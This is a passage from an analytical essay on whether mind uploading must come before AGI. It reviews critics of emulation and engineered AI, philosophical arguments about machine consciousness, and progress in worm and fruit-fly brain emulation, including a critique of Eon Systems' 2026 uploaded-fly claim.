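Stross thinks human-equivalent AI is unlikely and uploading is possible, but this doesn't establish the necessity claim, because his argument doesn't rule out AGI as defined here. By human-equivalent AI he means a machine with consciousness and a will of its own. He expects people to build machines that perform human-like tasks, understand ordinary language and take hints. He even describes, following the novelist Karl Schroeder, an AI whose sense of self is attached to the person it serves, so that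 it feels that person's needs as its own. Such a machine would be an AGI if it could do the full range of human intellectual work.

The argument from motive does not favour uploads as workers either. An employer who objects to moody software has the same reason to object to an uploaded clerk, who would be as moody as the original. But people might want uploading for themselves, to escape death, and would pay for it whether or not employers were interested. That would be a reason to expect money for uploading, but not a reason to think either technology is easy or hard.

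The best reply to Stross came from a commenter who said he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a self-regarding AI tomorrow if they could, "and damn the consequences". An argument from motive works only if everyone who can build the machine chooses not to. The helpful machines Stross did expect have arrived, and customers have turned out to want them as generally capable as possible.

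### Minds without separate layers

The journal The New Atlantis has published several essays against the idea that a mind is like a computer program. The most thorough is *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers* (2009) by Ari Schulman, then one of its editors. It starts with an office worker whose boss wants the books on a shelf in alphabetical order. The worker could use either of two methods, and the boss would see the same shelf. One is to find the first title, move it to the front, and repeat this for the remaining books. The other is to pick any book, put the earlier titles on its left and the later ones on its right, then sort each side in the same way.

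Computer engineers rely on this separation between what a system does and how it does it. They design a machine in layers, each of which a programmer can understand without looking at the one below, so the same program can run on very different chips. Nobody designed the brain, and Schulman argues that its layers are tangled, because changes in the mind alter the brain and changes in brain chemistry alter the mind. People who speak of the mind as software are therefore assuming that it can be separated from the brain in this way, and they need to show that it can.

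Schulman then describes the history of AI as a retreat from trying to reproduce human reasoning directly. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote Logic Theorist for that purpose in 1955. By the late 1970s researchers had found that such methods couldn't handle a children's story or an obstacle course, so they turned to general techniques that learn from large amounts of data. Some enthusiasts for thinking machines then proposed working at a still lower level, by copying the brain neuron by neuron. Schulman takes the long failure to reproduce reasoning directly as a sign that the mind can't be fully described as a procedure, and says we should become more confident of this the longer the failure lasts. But he allows that duplicating the mind at a very low level "may indeed prove possible".

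Schulman comes closer to supporting the necessity claim than any other critic discussed here, because on his account designing a mind looks hopeless while copying one remains open. But he calls the question about procedures open as well, and he has doubts about copying. A neuron has no design specification, so researchers can only watch what it does and can never be sure they have seen everything. He asks how accurate a copy must be, since a processor that was right 99.9% of the time would make a million mistakes in every billion instructions. Brains are noisy, so they presumably tolerate errors that would crash a computer, though nobody knows how many. He also thinks the owners of a copied mind wouldn't know how to control it, improve it or put it to use. The last of these seems too pessimistic, because people employ one another without understanding how brains work.

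Schulman took up emulation again in December 2009, in a blog post for The New Atlantis, after news reports that IBM had simulated a cat's brain. He says that researchers can emulate a brain only when they can answer four questions:

1. What program does the mind run?
2. In what set of basic instructions is it written?
3. Which structure in the brain carries out those instructions?
4. Which physical properties of the brain can a simulation ignore?

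IBM's team had in effect assumed that the neuron is the basic unit, that only its electrical firing matters, and that the program is in the connections. They did not justify leaving out the rest. Schulman points out that they could have simplified their neurons further, simulated more of them, and announced an ape-scale or human-scale brain, and that this label would have meant just as little.

This is a useful check on inflated claims. The first question is too demanding, though, if answering it requires understanding the program. In Hanson's comparison with old software, the scan supplies the program and nobody has to understand it. Schulman himself says in the same post that a perfectly accurate model of the brain might not improve our understanding of the mind.

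The physicist Mark Gubrud objected in the comments that a computer can simulate a jet engine, although a jet engine isn't a computer. He also argued that neurons are too noisy for exact biological detail to matter. Schulman answered that small errors might cancel out or build up into wildly different behaviour, and that nobody yet knows which. He added that he considers AGI an open question, so the post rules out neither technology.

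Gubrud attacked uploading in a June 2010 post for the same blog. He argues that taking a brain apart and running a copy kills the person, and that when Moravec and Kurzweil speak of a "pattern" that survives, they have brought back the soul under another name. In the comments he says he would be surprised if, thirty years later, there were no machines able to do anything a human can. His argument is against uploading as a way to escape death, and it doesn't rule out an upload being the first AGI. That would only require the copy to do what the person could do, as a copy of an accountant could still do accounts even if the accountant were dead.

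Schulman has since changed his mind about much of this. In *Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal* (The New Atlantis, summer 2023), he says it may be time to abandon deep scepticism. He had good reasons for his earlier doubts. As a student in the 2000s, he used a neural network to match textbook titles to Amazon's listings, and found that correcting one set of false matches produced three more. He then worked on Cyc, whose engineers spent about 2,000 person-years entering common knowledge by hand. Language models impressed him because a single system could do so many things. GPT-4 scored in the 80th or 90th percentile on nearly every major academic test, and ChatGPT could usually work out what "it" refers to in "I left my raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet." Doing so takes the kind of unstated knowledge that earlier programs could not handle.

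He still denies that these systems are conscious, and therefore that they are intelligent in the full sense. But his 2009 argument relied on AI's record of failure, so the field's later successes weaken it. Researchers succeeded with general learning from data, which his history had presented as one stage in a retreat to the level of the neuron, and they did not need to go down that far.

### How much would a scan miss?

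Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, wrote an essay on uploading for the New York Times in October 2015. The biologist PZ Myers quotes it at length in Freethought Blogs' *We'll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015). Miller first pointed out that the best wiring diagram of brain tissue at the time covered 1,700 synapses, and that a human brain has more than a hundred billion times as many. His "wild guess" was that mapping a connectome on that scale would take centuries.

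Second, he argues that a connectome would only be the beginning. It might give the average strength of each connection, but the strength changes from one signal to the next over periods from thousandths of a second to tens of seconds. Learning alters both the strength and the pattern of these changes over minutes to years, and the details differ from synapse to synapse. Miller compares a single fixed strength to a description of air traffic that lists only the average number of flights between each pair of airports. Every synapse contains more than 1,000 kinds of protein, and current theories suggest that its history determines how easily the next experience can change it. An upload without this dependence on history would soon lose its memories or have great difficulty forming new ones.

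Miller's estimate of centuries was for the wiring diagram, though people often cite it as his estimate for uploading. He is more pessimistic about the whole procedure. BioEdge's *Mind the gap* quotes him as writing that a civilisation "perhaps thousands or even millions of years from now" might be able to recreate a mind. He thinks it will be a very long time before we can even preserve a brain well enough to be of use to such people, but he sees no reason in principle why it could never be done.

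The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that Miller had described the complexity of the brain but ignored the pace of technology, and that the ratio between them is what matters. Marcus expects uploads within a century or two at most. A rough calculation supports him on the wiring diagram. Increasing 1,700 synapses a hundred-billion-fold takes about 37 doublings. If the largest map doubled in size every two years, that would take about 73 years, and if it doubled every five years, about 183. Miller's estimate of "centuries" therefore rests on a guess about the doubling time, which he had no way of knowing.

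The calculation doesn't help with his second point, which the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think* tries to answer. It says that the brain is noisy and highly redundant, so it is unlikely to depend on individual molecules. If molecules do matter, new methods of chemical preservation might lock them in place within minutes of death. The foundation's president, Kenneth Hayworth, compares human emulation to the moon landings, a project needing large resources for decades. The foundation also objects that the Blue Brain Project, a large simulation of rat cortex, already models hundreds of aspects of a neuron and doesn't give each synapse a single fixed strength.

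That last objection misses Miller's point, which was about what a wiring diagram can tell us. A model that lets synapse strengths change still needs the right values for each synapse in a particular person's brain. The foundation is more convincing when it describes how to find out which details matter, which is to run a simulation alongside experiments on real tissue and check whether the results match.

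Myers agrees with Miller but thinks complexity is only part of the problem. Two people's brains are equally complex, but a transhumanist who hopes to live forever needs a copy of their own. Myers therefore requires a copy that is exact down to single molecules and ion concentrations. A commenter answered that the copy only needs to be as similar to you as you were last night. Myers replied that even a fairly good copy would be like you after a near-fatal electric shock, a fall from a building and a hammer blow to the head. He may be right about personal survival, but an AGI made from a brain would have to think and learn properly without having to be a particular person.

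Miller's argument implies that uploading is a very long way off, but it doesn't cover engineered AI. In 2015, someone who accepted both his argument and the ability reading could have concluded that AGI was centuries away too. That conclusion is much harder to defend now that engineers have made so much progress without copying a brain. AI may also speed up the science that Miller thought would take so long. Uploads would then arrive sooner than he guessed, but with the help of an AI that came before them.

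### Can nobody model a brain?

Landgrebe and Smith make the most sweeping claim, that the brain's complexity puts both engineered AI and emulation out of reach forever. In *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), a press release from the University at Buffalo, they say that engineers can't even build a machine that rivals the cognitive performance of a crow. Smith grants that machine learning can beat people at tasks fully governed by fixed rules, but he denies that it can discover the rules of an open environment, as a brain does every day.

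The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) finds two arguments here, which he calls the argument from emulation and the argument from coping. Both are meant to show that AGI would require a complete and adequate model of a fully complex system. The first is about modelling the brain itself, and the second is about modelling the complex systems that an intelligent being has to deal with.

The argument from emulation by itself counts only against uploading. To extend it to engineered AI, one must also assume that emulation is the only way to get human-level intelligence, which Rapaport rejects. A reader who agrees with him could accept all the mathematics and still expect engineers to design an AGI.

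The argument from coping looks more promising for the necessity claim, since it is aimed at designed programs. But it is hard to see how somebody could accept it, reject the argument from emulation, and conclude that uploads are the only possible AGI. People cope with their surroundings without a complete model of them, and a faithful upload would do the same. Since an upload is a program, this would mean that a program doesn't need a complete model to cope, and the argument against designed programs would fail.

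Simon responds to the mathematical argument by saying that good approximations may be enough. He mentions NASA's DART, which deliberately struck an asteroid, and OSIRIS-REx, which brought back a sample from one. Navigators have no exact general formula for the paths of many bodies pulling on one another, but they can approximate those paths closely enough to get a spacecraft to its target. Rapaport adds that Landgrebe and Smith rule out only today's mathematical techniques, and that a perfect model may be unnecessary, or even unhelpful.

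These replies are strong for engineered AI, which doesn't have to match anything exactly. For uploading, their strength depends on how much error a mind can tolerate. An upload has to keep behaving like a sane person, but it needn't do exactly what its original would have done, just as a weather model can produce realistic weather without predicting next month's storms correctly. Small errors in the upload's learning rules might still add up over months, so the mathematics of complex systems is a more serious problem for uploading than for engineered AI.

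*In Our Own Image* (2024), which introduces a set of articles about the book, notes that it came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Landgrebe and Smith kept the core argument in a second edition. By then language models could hold a conversation on almost any subject, which is hardly a confined setting with fixed rules, and no one had given them a complete theory of their users or of the world. Defenders of the book could answer that a crow's real achievement is to find food and avoid danger in a changing physical world, which a language model doesn't attempt. But this would limit the argument to bodily skills, and AGI as defined here is about intellectual work.

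The table shows what each argument would rule out if it were sound.

| Critic | Engineered AI only | Uploading only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | | | For most of this century | |
| Stross, 2011 | | | | Yes, though he thinks conscious AI unlikely |
| Schulman, early 2009 | Tentatively; he largely gave up this scepticism in 2023 | | | |
| Schulman, December 2009 | | | | Yes |
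| Gubrud, 2010 | | | | Yes, except uploading as a way to survive death |
| Miller, 2015 | | For centuries or longer | | |
| Landgrebe and Smith, 2022 | | | For ever | |

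## Does a conscious machine need a human original?

Schulman still denies that language models are intelligent in the full sense, because he thinks they aren't conscious. Someone who shares his standard could still defend the claim that uploading must come before artificial general intelligence, even after engineers had built a machine that could do everything people can. They would say that the machine only behaves intelligently, that real intelligence requires experiences, and that the only way to get experiences into a computer is to copy a brain that already has them.

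Her standard is stricter than the definition of AGI given earlier, which leaves consciousness out. But someone who accepts her standard can still reject her conclusion, which also requires that only a copy could be conscious.

### Consciousness and competence

To be conscious is to have experiences, so that, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be you. A bat probably has experiences, and a stone probably doesn't. Intelligence, by contrast, is about what a system can do. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) gives the example of a desert ant learning its way home, which arguably shows intelligence whether or not the ant feels anything.

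Seth thinks that intelligence and consciousness can in principle exist without each other, but that some kinds of each may depend on the other. A creature probably can't feel regret, as opposed to mere disappointment, unless it can reason about where its choices will lead. Conversely, some abilities may require conscious experience. If so, engineers who built a machine with the full range of human abilities would also have made it conscious, without copying anyone. If no ability requires experience, an unconscious machine could do all the same work. Either way, the demand for consciousness is no reason to expect engineers to fall short of human abilities.

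### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that an upload would be conscious comes from Chalmers. He assumes that engineers can build a device that responds to incoming signals exactly as a particular neuron does, and that they can also duplicate any other parts of the brain that matter. Suppose surgeons put these devices into a woman's brain one at a time over several months.

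1. After each operation, her remaining neurons receive the signals they would have received anyway, so she behaves as she always did. If she said at the start that a tomato looked red, she will say so at every later stage.
2. Eventually she has no neurons left. Either her experience vanished at some point, or it faded gradually, or it lasted throughout.
3. Suppose it vanished when the surgeons replaced one component. They could have replaced that component in ten smaller pieces, and then her experience would have either faded over the ten or vanished with one of them. If it vanished, they could divide that piece again. In the end, all her experience would depend on one neuron or a part of one, which Chalmers considers extremely unlikely.
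4. Suppose it faded. At some stage she would see the tomato in black and white while sincerely insisting that it looked as red as ever. She would be conscious and thinking clearly, yet badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible too.
5. The remaining possibility is that her experience lasted, in which case the finished copy is conscious.

Chalmers concludes that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. He calls such a property an organisational invariant. A simulated rainstorm is dry because wetness is not an organisational invariant, but a simulated computer really is a computer because being a computer is one.

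According to Seth, the philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument begs the question. Anyone who thinks living neurons are essential will expect the woman's experience to change as she loses them, and she might not notice. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, compares her to an Alzheimer's patient with an electronic assistant that supplies the names he has forgotten, except that she doesn't know she has an assistant. Her reports can't count against fading, because the devices would make her give the same reports whatever happened to her experience. Chalmers therefore relies on a judgement that people couldn't be so wrong about themselves, which is reasonable but isn't a proof.

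A more serious objection is that nobody may be able to make the devices. Seth describes arguments by the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao that silicon parts would inevitably, or very probably, work differently from living ones. For example, neurons signal with nitric oxide, which passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some neurons also fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging molecules, which ties their signals to their metabolism. If imperfect devices changed the woman's behaviour, her experience could fade along with it without any paradox.

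Chalmers acknowledges that he assumes perfect duplicates. A real upload would be an approximation, perhaps good enough to do a person's job but still different from the brain in ways his argument doesn't cover.

### If the right organisation is enough

Chalmers's argument starts with a human brain, but his conclusion doesn't require one. If the devices that replace the brain are conscious because of their organisation, an identical set built in a factory would be conscious too, even though it never replaced a human one. So anyone who relies on Chalmers to show that uploads are conscious can't also say that uploads are the only machines that could be.

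Most people who expect conscious uploads accept some form of computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that this view depends on several claims that critics can attack separately, including the claim that ordinary computation can reproduce what the brain does. Computational functionalists also disagree about how closely a machine must resemble a brain to be conscious.

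According to Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, most functionalists think that the detailed processing between a brain's inputs and outputs matters for consciousness. On their view, an upload might be conscious while an engineered AI with the same behaviour was not. Uploads would have this advantage only until engineers built a machine with the right kind of processing.

Pelczar thinks that a system with the same inputs and outputs as your brain would have the same experiences, whatever its internal wiring. To argue for this, he imagines a switch that connects the rest of your brain to either your visual cortex or an enormous spreadsheet that lists the correct output for every input. If the wiring mattered, flipping the switch could completely change your experience of colour. Yet you would notice nothing, because the rest of your brain would receive the same signals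 either way. Pelczar finds it absurd that such a change could go unnoticed. He also thinks people are closer to building conscious machines than most of them realise.

The spreadsheet example has the same weakness as the gradual replacement, because the set-up guarantees that you won't notice a change. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, also reject the idea that inputs and outputs are probably enough. They would compare two systems by the effect that disturbing any internal part has on the others. A table of answers and a brain full of feedback loops might behave identically from outside but respond very differently to such a disturbance.

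Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness depends on this internal organisation, then any system that physically has it is conscious, whether the system is biological, artificial or simulated. They don't claim that every simulation has it, or that any existing computer does. In response to the common objection that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet, they say a sceptic must identify what the simulation lacks. On their account, the lack of a human original wouldn't count, because a system's history isn't part of its present organisation.

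### If the material matters

Seth thinks consciousness probably belongs only to living things. Like Schulman in 2009, he argues that brains lack a computer's sharp division between software and hardware. A brain's signals, chemistry and the processes that keep each cell alive all affect one another, and Seth doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from what it is. He does not claim to have disproved computational functionalism.

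One of his arguments uses mortal computation, an idea from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Ordinary software can outlast any particular machine, but this requires computers to use energy to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0. Brains use so little energy that they probably don't compute this way. If they compute at all, their computations may be inseparable from the tissue that performs them. The philosopher Wang Huaping applies the same idea to uploading, and argues that copying a brain's structure can't transfer its consciousness.

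If Seth is right, an upload on an ordinary computer is in the same position as a language model, because neither is alive. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) compares this to photosynthesis: if consciousness depends on the brain's biochemistry, a digital brain can't be conscious for the same reason that a simulated chloroplast can't photosynthesize. A human original wouldn't help, since the computer would contain only a record of the brain's chemistry.

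Integrated information theory leads to a similar conclusion without requiring life. The theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a single whole, measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch argue in *Consciousness* (2014) that even a computer simulating every synapse of a human brain would not have the brain's consciousness, just as a computer simulating a giant star doesn't bend space around itself. They suspect that the computer's circuits would count as many small systems with low Φ. But according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial silicon brain would be conscious if its physical parts affected one another much as a natural brain's do. Engineers could in principle design such hardware without scanning anybody's brain.

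Even if consciousness requires living tissue, a conscious machine wouldn't need a human original. Seth mentions existing systems that connect biological neural networks to computers. If a machine must be alive to be conscious, one built around cultured neurons has a better chance than a perfect digital copy of a person.

Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher at the University of Missouri, rejects uploading altogether in his chapter *The Myth of Mind Uploading* (2021). He identifies three assumptions behind it:

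- People can build realistic computational simulations of human brains.
- These simulations would have conscious minds like those of the brains they simulate.
- The original minds would survive in the simulations.

Piccinini considers the first two assumptions implausible and the third false. If the first is false, there can be no upload. The third is about whether a copy is the same person, and an upload could be a conscious AGI even if it were a new person. The second matters most to someone who wants a conscious machine. According to Seth, Piccinini has suggested elsewhere that some aspects of the mind may be computational while consciousness is not. A digital upload might then do a person's intellectual work without experiencing anything, and it would still be an AGI in the sense used here.

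Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort fourteen objections to digital consciousness by whether they concern the problems a system can solve, the method it uses, or its physical make-up. They also separate objections that imply digital consciousness is impossible from those that imply it is merely unlikely.

To defend the necessity claim, someone would have to find a feature that a digital copy can inherit from a brain but that no designer could ever put into a machine. None of the fourteen objections supplies one. Objections about physical make-up, such as those based on electromagnetic fields or quantum effects, apply equally to uploads and engineered AI if both run on ordinary chips. The objection that today's AI may process information in the wrong way might not apply to uploads, but engineers can change how AI processes information.

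### If nobody knows which details matter

If nobody knows which features of a brain make it conscious, an upload is more likely to be conscious than a machine designed from scratch. In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, his reply to Mandelbaum, Hanson identifies this ignorance as one of Mandelbaum's main points. A designer without this knowledge may leave out an essential feature, while someone who copies a whole brain in detail is more likely to include it by accident.

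Suppose, for illustration, that you think there is a 60% chance that organisation is all that matters for consciousness. If it is, you give an upload a 90% chance of having the right organisation and a particular engineered AI a 30% chance. The upload then has a 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% chance of being conscious, and the engineered AI has a 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% chance. Doubts about whether silicon can support consciousness lower both figures in the same proportion, so copying a brain reduces only the risk of getting the organisation wrong. If scientists discovered which features mattered, designers could include them, and the upload would lose most of its advantage.

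Block starts from the same ignorance but favours a different candidate. On the podcast Mindscape in January 2026, he discussed whether only "meat machines" can be conscious. Pelczar quotes Block's observation that the only systems we are sure are conscious turn electrical signals into chemical ones and back, and that we would be foolish to suppose this is unimportant. A digital upload keeps the brain's wiring but not its electrochemistry.

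Running an upload fast could make it an even worse copy. Agar points out that we aren't aware of much of what our brains do very quickly, such as working out where a tennis ball will land. He wonders whether consciousness is impossible above a certain speed. A functionalist would reply that every part of the upload speeds up together, so the relations between the parts stay the same. Nobody knows who is right. The question matters for Eth's plan, in which uploads would design an AGI while running perhaps a thousand times faster than people.

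Asking an upload whether it is conscious wouldn't settle the question, though its answer might be better evidence than a chatbot's. A language model has learned from many people's descriptions of their experiences, so it could produce such descriptions without having experiences itself. An upload would say it was conscious because it went through the same steps its original did when she examined her own mind. But Agar notes that it would go through those steps and reach the same answer even if no computer could have experiences.

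Expert opinion fits the idea that uploads would offer stronger evidence of consciousness than other machines but would not arrive sooner. In early 2025, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people, mostly specialists in digital minds, AI, philosophy and forecasting.

| Median estimate | Brain simulation | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some systems of this type could in principle have experiences | 88% | 70% |
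| Chance that the first conscious computer system will be of this type | 15% | 50% |

In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median estimate of the chance that nobody will ever create a conscious computer system was 20%. One participant thought brain emulation seemed the better candidate because it resembles structures already known to have a mental life, but added that the space of possible minds is very large. Another argument was that machine learning can in principle approximate any computation that an emulation performs. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take digital minds seriously. A 2024 survey covered 582 AI researchers who were not chosen for an interest in the subject. Eric Schwitzgebel reports in *AI and Consciousness* that 25% of them expected AI consciousness within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100.

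*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes that, given this uncertainty, people should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Researchers should therefore handle an emulated mouse as carefully as a real one. The stakes are higher when emulating people. Sandberg told Live Science, for *Uploading the Mind*, that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, which their makers would have a duty to look after.

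The rule is about how to treat an emulation, and following it doesn't require believing the emulation is conscious. It works only for copies, because an engineered AI has no original to compare it with. Its makers would need some other way to decide what they owed it.

### Agar's wager

Caution leads to the opposite conclusion for someone considering being uploaded. Agar argues that nearly anyone would be irrational to accept, even someone fairly confident that uploads are conscious. He bases his doubt on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagines sitting in a room and following an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those that come in. People outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that computers, which also follow rules for handling symbols, don't understand anything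 either.

Agar doesn't try to show that Searle is right. He asks what you should do if you think there is a 20% chance that he is. If you refuse to upload, you keep your life and whatever improvements your biological brain allows. If you accept, and the procedure destroys your brain, you either gain much greater powers or die and leave an unconscious program behind. Let p be the chance that the upload isn't conscious. Uploading is worth the risk only if

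(1 − p) × (extra benefit of a successful upload) > p × (loss from dying).

With p at 20%, the extra benefit must be worth more than a quarter of everything you would lose by dying. Agar thinks it would be worth less. He expects medicine to offer very long and healthy lives before uploading becomes possible, so candidates would have a great deal to lose. He also doubts they would value the extra powers very highly, just as most people wouldn't swap a one-in-ten chance of $1 million for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. Uploading might even change what they care about, and a mother may not want to become so intelligent that she loses interest in her children.

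The conclusion depends heavily on p. If p is 2%, the extra benefit need only be worth about a fiftieth of the loss, and many people might accept the risk. Agar replies that philosophers should rarely be that confident, given how many intelligent colleagues disagree with them.

He makes an exception for people who are dying anyway and have little to lose. This limits what his argument implies about the order of events. If healthy people refuse, selling uploads as a way to live longer will make less money, and the technology may arrive later. But the first upload needs only one volunteer, who could be terminally ill or could donate her brain after death. If Searle is right, she would gain nothing, but the program might still be able to do her job.

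## How far has brain emulation come?

Nobody is ready to try uploading a person yet. Researchers have complete wiring maps of a worm and a fruit fly, but they have mapped only about 0.2% of a mouse's brain and a far smaller share of a person's. Their models of these brains reproduce some activity and a few behaviours, but none learns as the animal does.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Even so, the cost of mapping has fallen from roughly $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the first worm map to about $100 for recent maps of young zebrafish. Recording living brains is harder to scale up. By late 2025, nobody had individually recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at the same time.

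| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for several animals | About 150 |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | About 100 |

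### Forty years with the worm's map

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first map of the worm's connections in 1986. It took them fifteen years because they had to follow each neuron through printed electron-microscope images and mark it with coloured pens. Nobody has yet emulated the worm, which suggests that a connectome isn't enough for an emulation.

The most advanced attempt is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in fine detail, with 14 kinds of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The body's movements change what the model senses, and the simulated worm wriggles towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. It does little else, and it can't learn, whereas a real worm can learn to associate a smell with food.

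Zhao and colleagues also had to work out much of the model by trial and error. They checked five representative neurons against electrical recordings and inferred the settings for the others by grouping similar cells. Because the map doesn't include the strength of each connection, they adjusted the strengths until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. This is a reasonable way to fill the gaps, but different settings can produce the same activity, so a good match doesn't prove the settings are right.

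Signals in the worm also often don't follow the routes that the wiring map predicts. Randi and colleagues found this by activating neurons in the worm's head with light and measuring how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. One reason is that neurons release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that carry such signals, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included them.

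Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40% to 50% of their synaptic connections, even though their neurons are in nearly the same places. Nobody knows how much these differences matter. They may be a nuisance to someone modeling a typical worm, but anyone who wants to copy a particular worm has to get them right.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

FlyWire, a consortium of biologists, computer scientists and volunteers, published its map of a female fruit fly's brain in October 2024. The map includes 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people corrected its mistakes.

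Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model using leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are among the simplest neuron models that produce spikes. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives while some of the total leaks away. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the chemical that the first neuron probably releases determines whether it excites or inhibits the second.

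Only one number had to be fitted: the effect of a single synapse, which is the same everywhere in the model. Shiu and colleagues chose it so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would make a particular feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then tested the model against experiments in which researchers had recorded, silenced or activated neurons in real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct.

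That result is remarkable for such a crude model, and it is the best evidence so far that wiring alone carries a lot of information about behaviour. But most of the tests concerned feeding and antenna cleaning, whose circuits biologists already knew well. The model's neurons are also silent until stimulated, whereas a living fly's brain is always active. The model leaves out hunger, mood and learning, so it responds to sugar the same way whether the fly is starving or full.

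### Did Eon Systems upload a fly?

In March 2026, the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking towards slices of banana. The fly stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats, while a cloud of flickering dots represents its brain. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal", a claim seen by millions of people.

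Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how it worked. The team had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body with 87 joints that other researchers had built from X-ray scans. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds:

1. Something happens to the body. If a leg touches sugar, the software activates taste neurons in the brain model. If virtual dust collects on the antennae, it activates touch neurons.
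2. The brain model calculates how this activity spreads through its neurons.
3. The software reads a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Two of them, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, and oDN1 controls forward speed. Others start grooming or feeding.
4. Controllers in the body carry out the commands. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle begins again.

The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. When oDN1 becomes active in the brain model, it signals the body to go forward, and the controller coordinates the six legs. In a living fly, neurons in the nerve cord, which is rather like our spinal cord, coordinate the legs. Eon Systems didn't simulate the cord. It used only a handful of the fly's 1,000 or more command neurons, and chose by hand how strongly each one would affect the body. The activity in the visual system had so little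 effect on behaviour that the company called it "decorative".

Andregg said the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". Shiu's model got that score in 2024, before it had a body, and the company's technical account reports no such test of the embodied fly.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which wants brain emulation to succeed, rejected the claim. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body that can already walk can hide almost any mistake in the brain model. Even a random signal could produce something that looked like a walking fly. The virtual world was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible action at each moment. The foundation would prefer to compare the model's internal activity with a real fly's, for example by checking whether the model has the internal compass that flies use to track their heading.

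This criticism of the video is convincing. A programmer could get much the same behaviour from three rules: groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk towards the food. Eon could find out how much the connectome contributes by scrambling its connections and checking whether the fly gets worse at feeding itself. But the criticism doesn't show that the brain model is wrong. Shiu and colleagues had already tested it against living flies, and those tests are much better evidence than the video.

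The foundation also says that a model without an individual's memories or synaptic strengths is generic and shouldn't count as an upload. Eon's fly is hard to classify by that standard. Its wiring comes from one particular female, but the model gives every synapse the same strength, and nobody tested it for anything she had learned.

Andregg acknowledges that the model has no rules for plasticity and that the fly can't form long-term memories. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's ability to learn, so the model isn't one yet. Eon's chief executive has since defended the claim by saying that uploading comes in levels. If so, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, and so was any other brain model that used real wiring.

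The technical account is more modest than the announcement. Eon Systems describes the fly as a research and demonstration platform, and says the results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour. The work is useful as a way of connecting a brain model to a body.

### The male fly

A newer map could help with the missing nerve cord. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) mapped the brain and nerve cord of a single male fly in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, published in Cell on 3 September. Their preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) call the fly map the largest brain map to date.

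With this map, a modeller can trace a command from the brain through the cord to the neurons that move the legs. Eon's team couldn't do that with the FlyWire map, so they had to rely on the trained controllers. Somebody would still have to model the muscles and work out how strongly each neuron drives them.

According to MRC-LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, just under 5% of the neurons in the male fly's brain are found only in males or differ between the sexes. Because these neurons make many connections, 12% of the brain's neurons are wired differently from a female's. A model built from a female's map would therefore get some of a male's circuits wrong.

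### Mice and people

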